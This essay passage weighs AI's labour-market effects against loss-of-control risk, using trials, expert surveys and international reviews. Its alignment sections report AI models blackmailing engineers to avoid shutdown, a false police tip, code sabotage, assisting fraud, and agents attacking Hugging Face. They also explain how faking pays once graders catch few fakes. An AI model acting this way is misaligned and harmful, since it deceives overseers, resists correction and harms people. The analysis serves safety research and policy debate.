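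Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in two states. A lottery gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 of them and $50 a month to the other 2,000. The larger payment was worth about 40% of the average participant's household income.

Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labour market participation rate was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar of payments, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They didn't find better jobs or earn more degrees overall, and they reported greater well-being only in the first year.

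These results would matter less in the situation Altman has in mind. A fall in hours is a drawback when workers are scarce, but if AI has already eliminated much of the work, someone who works less may leave a job open for somebody else. The trial also added $12,000 a year to existing wages, which is much less than most people would lose if their occupation disappeared.

### When many occupations shrink at once

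A remedy can look better in a trial than it would on a national scale. Suppose 100 office workers lose their jobs and there are 60 suitable vacancies nearby. A programme trains 20 of them, and all 20 find jobs. The other 80 compete for the remaining 40 vacancies, so half of them succeed. In a trial, the training would appear to raise employment from 50% to 100%, but 60 people would have found work with or without it.

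This matters less when a programme is small and employers are expanding, but a great deal if AI removes jobs in many occupations at once. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimate for wage insurance doesn't allow for such effects, which would become relevant if the scheme covered many more people. Jacobs makes a similar point about industry training, which may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

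A broad shock would also leave workers with fewer occupations to move into, and AI-exposed workers who retrained did well mainly by moving to less exposed occupations. Year Up prepares young people for entry-level jobs in technology and finance, office work of a kind where AI may already be reducing hiring. Employers cover 59% of its $28,290 cost per person by paying for interns, which they would have little reason to do if they stopped hiring beginners.

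Wage insurance would not cover graduates who never got a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure. This gap matters because, in the payroll data, firms adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people. If wages fell across the economy, the scheme would also have to pay out more just as tax receipts were falling.

More encouragingly, Card and colleagues found that employment programmes are more likely to show benefits in a recession. However, employers start hiring again when a recession ends, and they might not if AI has taken over the work. Cash would still help people if there were no vacancies, but a trial funded by outside donors can't show how a government would pay for it. Payments of $1,000 a month would cost $1.2 trillion a year for every 100 million adults. Countries without large AI companies might also have trouble taxing those companies' profits.

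### Training away known faults

AI companies have had some clear successes in correcting their models. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe the company's work on this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). According to Anthropic's summary, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of tests, but no Claude model has done so in the same evaluation since Haiku 4.5.

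The training examples deliberately differed from the tests. In the examples, the user, rather than the model, faced an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or getting around oversight. This difference makes the result more impressive, because a model trained on blackmail scenarios might learn only to avoid blackmail. The improvement has also lasted through several generations of models.

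It is still a narrow result. Successive models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the change came from this training. Newer models may also have learned about the blackmail test from published accounts of it. And a developer can remove one fault completely and still have others that nobody has tested for. Haiku 4.5, which had a perfect score on the test, is the model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four further failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

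Training on good behaviour can even backfire. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports experiments on four models in three areas of behaviour, including privacy. In every case, further training on examples of good behaviour in an area made the model behave worse in that area. The damage was mostly limited to that area, whereas the cheating in Qi and colleagues' experiment spread from one graded task to others. A developer who adds examples about privacy therefore has to test privacy again, even if the examples look good.

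Developers would benefit from knowing such effects in advance. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of more than 5,000 questions about how particular training data would change particular models. Leading AI models answered them poorly when asked directly. The team developed better signals and used them to remove suspect examples from real training data. This usually improved the resulting models' scores on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear. Developers therefore still discover many side effects only after training.

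### Looking inside models

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, could reveal faults that the model conceals when it answers. Researchers can sometimes also use it to change a model's behaviour, as Anthropic did by suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader.

Changing a model's behaviour is easier than making it safe. Suppressing a model's internal representation of a grader might make it more honest, or might only make it worse at its work. In a fairer test of interpretability as a remedy, researchers would plant hidden faults in some models but not others. One group of auditors would examine the models' internals and another only their answers, and the researchers could compare how many faults each group found and how many false alarms it raised. Even a good result would leave some doubt, because faults that arise by themselves in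 training may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Testing before release

Evaluating a model before release is a remedy only if the evaluations find a fault and the company then acts on it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations.

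The company responded well, but the tests had missed the problem. Bengio and colleagues give another reason for caution, that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes having a reasoning model search real conversations for user responses that suggest a model has done something wrong. This could find faults that no tester had thought of, but only after users had encountered them.

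Adding more tests can also give a company false confidence. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, thezvi distinguishes between using failures to find an underlying problem and patching each failure. Patching improves scores on known tests even if the underlying problem remains. A company could check for this by keeping some tests secret from the people who train the model and seeing whether scores on those improve too.

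### Models that outgrow their overseers

Methods that work today could fail on more capable models because training depends on a person or program recognising bad work. Suppose a model can do a task honestly and earn 0.5 points on average, or fake the result. A fake earns 1 point if the grader accepts it and loses 1 point if the grader catches it. If the grader catches 90% of fakes, faking earns an average of −0.8 points, so training discourages it. If the model improves until the grader catches only 10%, faking earns an average of 0.8 points, so the same training encourages it. Training encourages faking once the grader catches fewer than 25% of fakes.

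The training method in this example hasn't changed, but its success with weaker models depended on a grader good enough to judge them. The o3 experiments also suggest that a model which is honest because it expects its grader to reward honesty has little reason to stay honest once it realises that the grader can't recognise a lie.

Developers can give graders more help, including from other AI systems, which could keep the detection rate high even as models improve, but the helpers have to be trustworthy as well as capable. In DeepMind's experiment, some copies of a model reported cheating while others cheated. Rehearsals in which a weak overseer supervises a strong model rely on better tools to check the work afterwards, and no such tools would exist for a model more capable than any available checker.

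The outlook is better if capabilities grow in small steps, because developers can then check whether old methods still work on each new generation of models. The lasting improvement on the blackmail test shows that some do. But this approach works only if developers notice a failure while they can still correct it. It gives little reassurance about a sudden jump in ability, or about a model that behaves well only until it no longer needs to.

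### Political and technical obstacles

Many economic remedies fail to reach people for political reasons. The United States spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers, compared with about $25 billion on Pell Grants for students, according to Jacobs and Canedy. They found that apprenticeships were the most successful kind of training, but only 2% of federally supported training involved one. In 2012, when unemployment averaged about 8%, funding for the programmes in the Mathematica Policy Research trial was at its lowest in more than a decade. Hyman and colleagues trace wage insurance proposals back to at least 1984, but the trade scheme they studied still covered only a small group of workers.

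These examples support the view that economists know what to do and governments won't do it, which is largely right for a moderate shock. Job counselling and wage insurance have both paid for themselves, and good industry training has raised earnings for years. Governments could expand all three now and measure the results.

The view is much weaker for very fast automation. About 200,000 Americans a year receive training vouchers. If AI displaced eight million workers, roughly 5% of the workforce, retraining them all at that rate would take 40 years. Putting them all through a programme as expensive as Year Up would cost about $226 billion, which a rich country could afford, but the graduates would still need jobs. If politicians agreed tomorrow to protect everyone from the five-year version of Korinek and Suh's AGI scenario, they still wouldn't know which response would work, because economists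 have models and small trials of cash payments but no programme tested in anything like those conditions.

Alignment remedies face fewer obstacles to adoption than economic ones. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and each can change its methods without waiting for a legislature, which is faster than a government can rewrite its unemployment system. In August 2026, thezvi quoted a report that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold because unreleased models were showing signs of misalignment.

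But easy adoption depends on companies wanting to act. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk-management measures were still voluntary. If a method makes a model slower or less useful, it costs the developer money, and competitors can decline to use the method. Companies might then need a law or an agreement among themselves, which would bring back the political problem.

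Political obstacles can also shrink quickly in an emergency. During the pandemic, US authorities introduced a bonus for people who found work, and research cited by Hyman and colleagues found that it raised employment. A government that sets a payment too low can raise it the following month, although the delay will hurt people. An emergency might also persuade AI companies to cooperate, but they would still need a method that worked on their current model. If the model had already escaped their control, they might have no chance to correct a mistake.

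## Expert surveys, forecasts and international reviews

Nobody can test wage insurance in an economy where machines do most of the work, or an alignment method on a model that can't be switched off. People who plan for such conditions have to rely partly on what experts expect. Experts' survey answers are also evidence of how settled their fields are, because researchers who have resolved the basic questions should agree on them.

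An average forecast can hide how much experts agree. If ten experts each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, they agree on how uncertain to be, and the average is 5%. The average is also about 5% if nine of them say 0.1% and the tenth says 49%, even though the tenth disagrees fundamentally with the rest. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed forecasts from LEAP, a three-year series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. They found that about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

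Experts can also agree and be wrong. They may all have read the same few studies, or they may use the same rule of thumb because they have nothing better. Agreement is a better sign that research is mature if it rests on predictions that could have been wrong but turned out to be right.

### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) invited 4,866 experts to take a survey that lasted about eight hours and paid $100 an hour. Only 147, or 3%, finished it. The team kept 121 responses, 69 from economists and 52 from people at AI companies and policy institutes. Only two of the economists came from a list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Participants were younger, more often European and less widely published than those invited. The team reweighted the answers by experience and region, which changed the results little,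 but reweighting can't correct for the possibility that people with strong views on AI were more willing to spend eight hours on the survey.

The survey described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows their median forecasts for the United States, first overall and then for the rapid scenario.

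| Measure | Recent figure | Forecast for 2050 | Forecast for 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Even without AI, the share of adults in the labour force would fall as the population ages. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or about ten million jobs, to AI. The economists expected unemployment of 6% in 2030 if progress is rapid. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

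These forecasts are much milder than Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, in which growth becomes about ten times faster and wages collapse. This is partly because AI in the rapid scenario surpasses people at most tasks, while AGI can do all of them. The economists also expected firms to take a long time to adopt AI, as they did with electricity and personal computers.

The economists disagree more than their median forecasts suggest. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for labour force participation in 2030, the middle 80% of the probability ran from about 57% to 65%. For 2050 with rapid AI progress, it ran from about 45% to 65%. At the low end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. The economists therefore agree fairly closely about an economy much like today's, but far less about the rapid-progress scenario, which would matter most.

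Their disagreement could be about how fast AI will progress or about how that progress will affect the economy. Suppose two economists both expect participation to fall by 7 points if AI progress is rapid and by 3 points otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are falls of 3.4 and 4.2 points. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 20% chance and still expect a 3-point fall without it, but one expects rapid progress to lower participation by 4 points and the other by 20. Their overall forecasts are then falls of 3.2 and 6.4 points.

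Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in their survey was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI will improve. Tom Cunningham, an economist now at METR, had concluded the opposite. The theoretical models had also given reason to expect disagreement mainly about technology, because Acemoglu's differs from the full-automation models mainly in its technological assumptions. The survey result depends on everyone having imagined roughly the same rapid scenario. If one economist pictured robots at work in every factory and another pictured robots that few firms had bought, the analysis would count their difference as one about economics.

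Tawil, who mapped the debate for the Carnegie Endowment, finds disagreement on both subjects. Experts alarmed about jobs expect AI to keep improving and firms to adopt it easily. A more patient group expects technical limits and slow adoption, and an excited group expects higher productivity to create many new jobs.

### One answer, two meanings

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a survey of economists, which Furman (2026) lists as *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI*. Bharat Chandar, a panel member who co-wrote the ADP payroll study, reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that eight of the 16 panelists predicted no net change in jobs, five predicted net losses and two predicted net growth. He adds that all 15 who answered expected AI to raise productivity.

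The question about jobs gave no time horizon and didn't define a net loss. Chandar took it to mean a fall in labour force participation among people of prime working age over about 50 years. He predicted a loss because he expects AI to make people rich enough to work less, and he doubts that most people will be unable to find jobs. Someone who expected mass unemployment within a decade would have given the same answer. Chandar suspects that "no change" was similarly broad, and that some of the eight used it to mean a very small change and others to mean that they were very unsure. The split of eight, five and two is therefore a poor measure of how much the economists disagree.

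*Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*, an article from Chicago Booth, describes a panel of economists who were very uncertain about AI's effect on employment. The panel gave a clearer answer to a more specific question. More than half agreed that within ten years AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers in rich countries, and 13% disagreed.

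Economists also agree on some remedies, though the trials don't always support them. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72% supported retraining credits of up to $25,000 a year for workers displaced by automation. The median economist expected these to raise labour force participation by half a percentage point by 2030. Offering training had no visible benefit in the large US trial of public employment services, although the credits are more generous and aimed at a narrower group.

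A package of longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance had 62% support, but the median economist expected it to have no effect on participation. Yet Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that wage insurance raised employment. The longer benefits might cancel that gain, or the economists may not have known about the study.

### What AI researchers expect

A survey by the research project AI Impacts was for several years the standard source on AI researchers' fears. The 2,778 people who took part in autumn 2023, about 15% of those invited, had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent gave about a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

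Small changes in wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave a median date of 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every task, but 2116 for when machines could fully take over every occupation. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents, who were experts in building AI rather than in forecasting its effects, had no settled view.

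In July 2025, AlexChalk was still asking other forum users for a newer survey with results similar to Katja Grace's from 2024 (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). LEAP is now the closest successor to that survey, and it covers both economic disruption and superintelligence risk. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes. A separate group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, answers the same questions.

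Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked experts about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their median answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

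Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one of that size occurred.

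These figures measure superintelligence risk only approximately. The question might cover a disaster in which people used AI as a weapon, and it would leave out a permanent loss of control that killed few people. The experts thought smaller harms were much more likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They thought the most likely sources were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires a superintelligent system.

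After LEAP's first round, the institute reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The figure was the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid, not the probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a forum page about the panel, records that the institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

Official statistics will eventually show when an economic forecast was wrong, but forecasts of a 2% and a 10% chance of catastrophe would both look reasonable as long as no catastrophe happens.

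### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check, and experts have repeatedly underestimated those abilities. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months in 2022. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

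In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. About a year later, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). A 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year, so a solution in the first year was unlikely but consistent with the forecast.

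A third forecast concerned METR's measure of the longest software tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need for them. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. This increase was 84% of what the median expert had expected over eight months.

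Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts raised their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.2 on a ten-point scale, and its superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. If forecasters keep raising their forecasts, the earlier ones were too cautious. One revision isn't enough to establish that, but together with the missed forecasts it is a reason to treat the panel's dates as too late. In spring 2026, the median expert expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that AGI exists, assuming it happens this century.

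Experts can underestimate AI's abilities, such as how quickly it will learn mathematics, and still be right that it won't kill a tenth of humanity. But all of the risk forecasts are higher for faster progress. If the experts have underestimated the chance of rapid progress, their overall estimates of catastrophe and of job losses are probably both too low.

Few economic forecasts have reached their target dates. The best known may be Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate that about 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation over perhaps a decade or two. US employment has grown since then, but that doesn't refute the estimate, because they assessed which jobs machines could take over and didn't predict how many people would lose work. Most forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues are for 2030 or 2050. The exceptions concern whether the United States will adopt each of six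 policies by the end of December 2026. Economists gave each policy a chance of 15% or less.

AI researchers have a record of forecasting errors, but the errors are informative because they are all in the same direction. Economists have almost no forecasting record on this subject.

### The International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, is useful for comparing the two fields because it covers labour market impacts and loss of control under the same headings. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its evidence dates from before December 2025.

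Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control requires AI systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the chance. For example, a model that runs cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. They say the effect on jobs depends on how capable AI becomes, how quickly, and how soon firms adopt it. The table summarises the missing evidence and possible remedies they list.

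| | Labour market impacts | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence gaps | Which workers use AI, and how use relates to hiring and pay; what new jobs AI creates; which protections for workers are effective | Detailed accounts of how control could be lost; the level of ability at which safeguards should become compulsory; whether today's behaviour will carry over to stronger systems |
| Mitigations | Slower deployment; AI designed to complement workers; better monitoring of adoption, employment and wages | More varied training; study of models' internals; AI systems that oversee other AI systems; monitoring of written reasoning; structured arguments that a system is safe |

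Most of the gaps in the labour research are missing data, so in terms of the five tests, economists mainly need better measurement. A statistical office could ask firms which employees use AI and link the answers to payrolls, much as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark. The gaps on loss of control are harder to fill because safety researchers have not agreed on how to define what they should measure. They can test whether a model deceives its overseers, but they don't know how much deception, combined with which other abilities, would let it escape control.

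There are more remedies for loss of control, and they are more specific, but Bengio and colleagues call alignment an open scientific problem and describe methods for containing misaligned systems as nascent. They list more varied training as a possible way to prevent misalignment, but this already looks less certain, because the framework that van der Weij and colleagues published in December predicts that varied training, for a fixed amount of computing, favours reward-seeking. Both could be right, since variety might stop a model from learning a narrow wrong goal but also teach it to look for whatever earns reward.

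The remedies for workers are vaguer than the research behind them. The labour section says retraining has had mixed results but doesn't mention wage insurance, which has better evidence. The advice to build AI that complements workers is also hard to follow because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, developers often can't predict whether a system will replace people or help them.

### What events have overtaken

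The report's account of AI's abilities went out of date within months. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, and that the length of tasks they could manage had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, half an hour in December 2025 would have become about 50 minutes by May 2026, but by METR's measure the length was over three hours.

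Bengio and colleagues also wrote that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible", because agents lost track of longer tasks and often couldn't adapt to obstacles. They had only rudimentary laboratory examples of models that disabled simulated oversight or copied themselves to new servers. Live Science reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. In July, OpenAI's agents organised the attack on Hugging Face.

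Their main conclusion was that current systems couldn't cause a loss of control, and no event has refuted it. Hugging Face was able to stop the attack. To escape for good, a system would have to hide, obtain computing power and resist shutdown over a long period. But one reason for reassurance was that agents failed at long tasks, and that reason is now much weaker.

The findings on jobs have held up better. Bengio and colleagues reported no clear effect on overall employment and some decline among young workers in exposed occupations. The ADP data to June 2026 fit that description, though the gap for young workers has grown. Employment changes more slowly than AI models do, so a review of it stays useful for longer. The report's outlook for jobs has held up less well. Bengio and colleagues warned that disruption would probably speed up if agents learned within a few years to manage longer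 and more complex work, and agents have made much of that progress in less than a year.

### The United Nations panel

A second international review, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared in July 2026. It contains the first findings of a 40-member panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The members describe the text as a broad consensus that no individual has to endorse in full.

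The panel is blunter about control than the February report. It finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. It also estimates faster growth in the length of tasks agents can complete, with a doubling every four to seven months.

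The panel argues that AI could create good jobs if governments and firms invest in skills, new ways of working and labour-market institutions. Without that investment, AI could displace workers and shift wealth to the owners of capital. To support the hopeful outcome, the panel notes that more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. That is good evidence about past technologies, but it is open to Korinek and Suh's objection that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks.

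The two reviews do not independently confirm each other, because they share contributors and draw on much of the same research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, advised on the earlier report. Both reviews describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong policy and governments that wait may act too late. The dilemma applies to both economic disruption and superintelligence risk, though a government can usually reverse a bad employment policy.

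### Two appeals in July 2026

Researchers and AI company staff also made two public appeals that month. Four economists, including Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Cunningham, made the first on 13 July. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They called for more research on the economic effects and for work to begin on policies and institutions. Brynjolfsson said that AI's capabilities are advancing "far faster than our understanding of the economic implications".

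On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Such tools would give researchers more time to learn how to align models, so the request suggests that many signatories don't expect alignment research to keep up on its own.

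A list of signatures is weaker evidence of agreement than a survey, because it leaves out people who declined to sign. Acemoglu and Korinek both backed the economists' appeal, although Acemoglu had estimated a very small gain in productivity and Korinek's AGI scenarios have extremely fast growth. They agree that the subject is urgent but disagree enormously about what will happen. The employees know the newest models better than almost anyone outside the companies, but they are self-selected, and some of their employers might gain from rules that slowed competitors.

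The appeals show what each group thinks it lacks. The economists mostly want to understand what is coming, and they already have some tested policies for a moderate shock. The AI employees want the means to slow a process their own companies are speeding up. Slower progress could help with both problems, and Bengio and colleagues list slower deployment among the remedies for workers. But the employees' letter is about AI research inside the companies, and a government could slow the use of AI in offices without slowing that research.

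## The case for putting the economic problem first

Acemoglu backed the economists' appeal in July 2026, but he had begun urging people years earlier to worry about AI's present effects instead of superintelligence. In a 2021 Washington Post article, he told readers to be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He called the effect on jobs the most ominous of AI's current harms.

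Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021) that present harms are no evidence against future ones. For example, climate change already contributes to hurricanes, but that doesn't show it won't cause famines by 2100. Alexander found no argument in Acemoglu's article that superintelligence would be safe.

This reply is logically sound, but Acemoglu's claim could instead be that attention is limited and should go where the harm is. Several other writers defend that claim, though few are concerned only with jobs. They also mention surveillance, disinformation, biased algorithms and the power of technology companies. Their arguments, if they work, support prioritizing present harms as a group, and a funder who accepted them would still have to decide how much to spend on workers.

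### A more certain harm

The simplest argument is that AI has begun to harm workers while no superintelligence exists, and that a known harm should come before a hypothetical one. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes a version of this argument. They support continuing some research on extinction but deny that the subject deserves the same priority as pandemics or nuclear war.

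They compare the opposing view to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. By that logic, an infinite harm outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, so we should all become monks. But they point out that governments don't treat asteroids this way. They spend little on preventing a strike that could wipe out humanity because one is so unlikely.

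In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) answers with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100. For a technology that might end the species, Price suggests a crude upper limit of one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. He thinks the comparison with Pascal fails because experts' estimates of AI risk are far from tiny. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 even if progress is slow.

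Price's rule shows that people should take the risk seriously, but not that they should put it first. Richards and colleagues could accept the rule, fund some research on extinction and still spend more on workers.

A bigger difficulty for their argument is that the economic harm that is certain is fairly small. Employers have probably cut entry-level hiring in some office jobs, but mass displacement is still a forecast. Acemoglu acknowledged in September 2026 that US job losses had been small so far, and said he was worried about the medium and long term, according to elDiarioAR's *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía*. He also said that he couldn't rule out extinction, though he doesn't consider it the main threat.

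*Harms of AI* (Acemoglu, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that AI's economic and political harms were imminent or substantial, but argued for studying them before they became hard or impossible to reverse. That is a good reason for research, but alignment researchers give the same reason for studying loss of control. Certainty therefore justifies putting the economic problem first only for the harm already visible, which is modest. Anyone who gives it priority for fear of mass unemployment has to weigh that forecast against forecasts of losing control of AI.

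### Harm to people now alive

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp appeal to the rights of living people to argue against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Longtermists may multiply a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people and get a result far larger than any harm to someone alive today. Müller and Spielkamp reject this method because they think dignity and justice don't belong in such a sum, and that violating one person's rights isn't acceptable just because others gain more.

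This is a serious objection to longtermism, but the case for working on superintelligence risk doesn't depend on longtermism. A worker who is 25 in 2026 will be 49 in 2050. If the danger could arrive within decades, it threatens most of the people AlgorithmWatch wants to protect, and killing them would violate their rights too.

A defender could say that we owe more to people already suffering than to people who might suffer later. Many of us would spend more on rescuing trapped miners than on inspections that might save as many lives. But while the payroll data show that firms employ fewer young people in exposed occupations, nobody can say which graduates would otherwise have got those jobs. In that respect, the people missing out on jobs are more like those whom mine inspections protect than like the trapped miners.

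### Results that people can check and correct

Governments can see within a few years whether an employment policy has worked, and they can usually change it if it hasn't. Nobody could correct mistakes after a permanent loss of control. Richards and colleagues argue that planning for the distant future is impractical because the unknowns multiply the further ahead anyone looks. If money does more good where people can learn from results, this favours the economic problem.

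But delay also does less harm when mistakes can be corrected. A government that neglects unemployed graduates for two years can still help them afterwards, although some will never regain the lost pay. If it neglects the risk of losing control of AI, it may be unable to correct the mistake later. Acemoglu would reject part of this reply, because he thinks some economic damage could also become irreversible.

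The economists' advantage in speed is also smaller than it seems. The wage insurance study followed people for four years, while alignment researchers can test a training method in weeks. One clear advantage of the economists' results is that they measure the harm itself, whereas alignment experiments measure how models behave while people can still switch them off.

Richards and colleagues also argue that there will be time to respond. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have no reason to get rid of people until machines could run the mines, factories, ships and building sites without them. They call each step towards such automation a checkpoint, at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

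A checkpoint is useful only if somebody notices in time. In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff writes that the breach of Hugging Face went undetected for days and apparently spread to a second firm. Many of the checkpoints also depend on the economy. Machines that could run every mine and factory would make AI independent of people and bring the economy close to the point at which wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. Economists who track how many tasks machines can do would therefore be watching for both dangers, which is a good argument for funding this work.

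### Institutions for later problems

Müller and Spielkamp want today's decisions to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". They think AI safety researchers neglect a path to catastrophe in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and without cooperation nobody can deal with threats to human survival. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though they say the idea needs empirical research. Each step is uncertain, so the whole chain is less likely than any single step, as with Carlsmith's six premises.

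Acemoglu has made more specific proposals. In an article summarised in Yeni Akit's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı*, he recommends taxing income from labour and capital more equally. He calculates that where a machine and a worker could do a job at similar cost, the US tax system gives the firm a 20–25% cost advantage for choosing the machine. This encourages firms to install machines that are barely cheaper than workers, which is the worst kind of automation for workers in the task model. Removing the tax advantage would be worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrived, but it would do little to keep a superintelligent system under control.

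His second proposal, for independent public AI bodies partly modelled on the US National Institutes of Health, could help with both problems. These bodies would regulate AI and fund useful research that companies neglect. They could employ staff who understand how companies train models, expertise that an agency running only job centres would lack. Those staff could study the effects on jobs and also inspect dangerous training runs.

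Research on extinction risk can also help with present harms. Alexander gives the example of interpretability research, which could help explain how an algorithm makes parole decisions today and might later reveal whether a more capable system is hiding its goals. This counts against a claim by Richards and colleagues that making extinction a priority may impair efforts against known harms, but that the reverse is not true.

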